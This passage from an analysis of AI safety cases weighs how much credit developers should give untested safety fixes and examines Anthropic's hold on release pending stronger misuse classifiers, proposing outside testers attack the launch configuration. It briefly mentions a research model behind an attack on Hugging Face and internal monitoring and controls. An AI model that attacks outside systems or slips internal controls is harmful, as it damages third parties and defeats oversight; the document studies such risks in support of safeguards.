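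The rules will sometimes overstate the risk. If the hypothetical developer had a 70% chance of a working patch, its average risk on day 1 would be 2.2 in 10,000, less than half the 5 in 10,000 on the schedule. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious evaluations can amount to "crying wolf" and burden companies for no benefit. People who use a model for legitimate research would also lose access for a month.

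Kaur sets the standard of evidence by comparing the harm from releasing an unsafe model with the harm from an unnecessary delay. If relying on a failed fix is L times as harmful as delaying a release when the fix works, a developer should rely on the fix only when it is at least L/(L + 1) confident that the fix works. For a minor fault with L = 2, the threshold is 67%, so an engineer whose honest estimate is 70% could credit the fix without further testing. With L = 100, the threshold is 99%. Reaching that from 70% would take six passes on the harder tests described earlier, or 36 replays.

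Some services are too important to restrict for a month. If hospitals depend on a model, the developer could credit the fix provisionally for two weeks, and the credit would expire unless someone completed a named test by then. The safety case should state that the credit is provisional and show the risk without it. The expiry date keeps an unchecked assumption from becoming permanent, though it doesn't make the fix any more likely to work.

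### Anthropic's hold on general release

A developer that has not yet released a model can avoid the question of interim credit by delaying its release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and described steps Anthropic had already taken towards them, including a pause in the general release of new frontier models. In a passage quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), he explained that Anthropic's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause would last until the company could improve them.

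The six-week delay applies to pretraining, the first stage of building a new model, according to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic postponed that stage from November to January. CyberScoop instead described the six weeks as a delay to release. Amodei gave a condition for the hold on release but didn't give a date.

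Under the hold, planned improvements earn no credit until they exist. Outsiders can easily check that the company is keeping to it, because they can see whether a new model is on general release. The pretraining delay is harder to check. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might simply have reached a natural gap between training runs.

Holding back a public release doesn't protect against failures inside the company. The research model behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face was never meant for release. Anthropic dealt with this risk separately by limiting employees' use of one frontier model while the company continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

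The hold's value as a safeguard depends on the condition for lifting it. Anthropic's condition is that the classifiers improve, and the company could decide they have as soon as it retrains them. It would then be releasing a more capable model while relying on an untested fix. Under a stricter condition, outside testers would attack the launch configuration, which would have to meet a standard that Anthropic had published beforehand. CyberScoop reports that evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have "employee-like access" to Anthropic's models, so the company already has outsiders who could run such a test.
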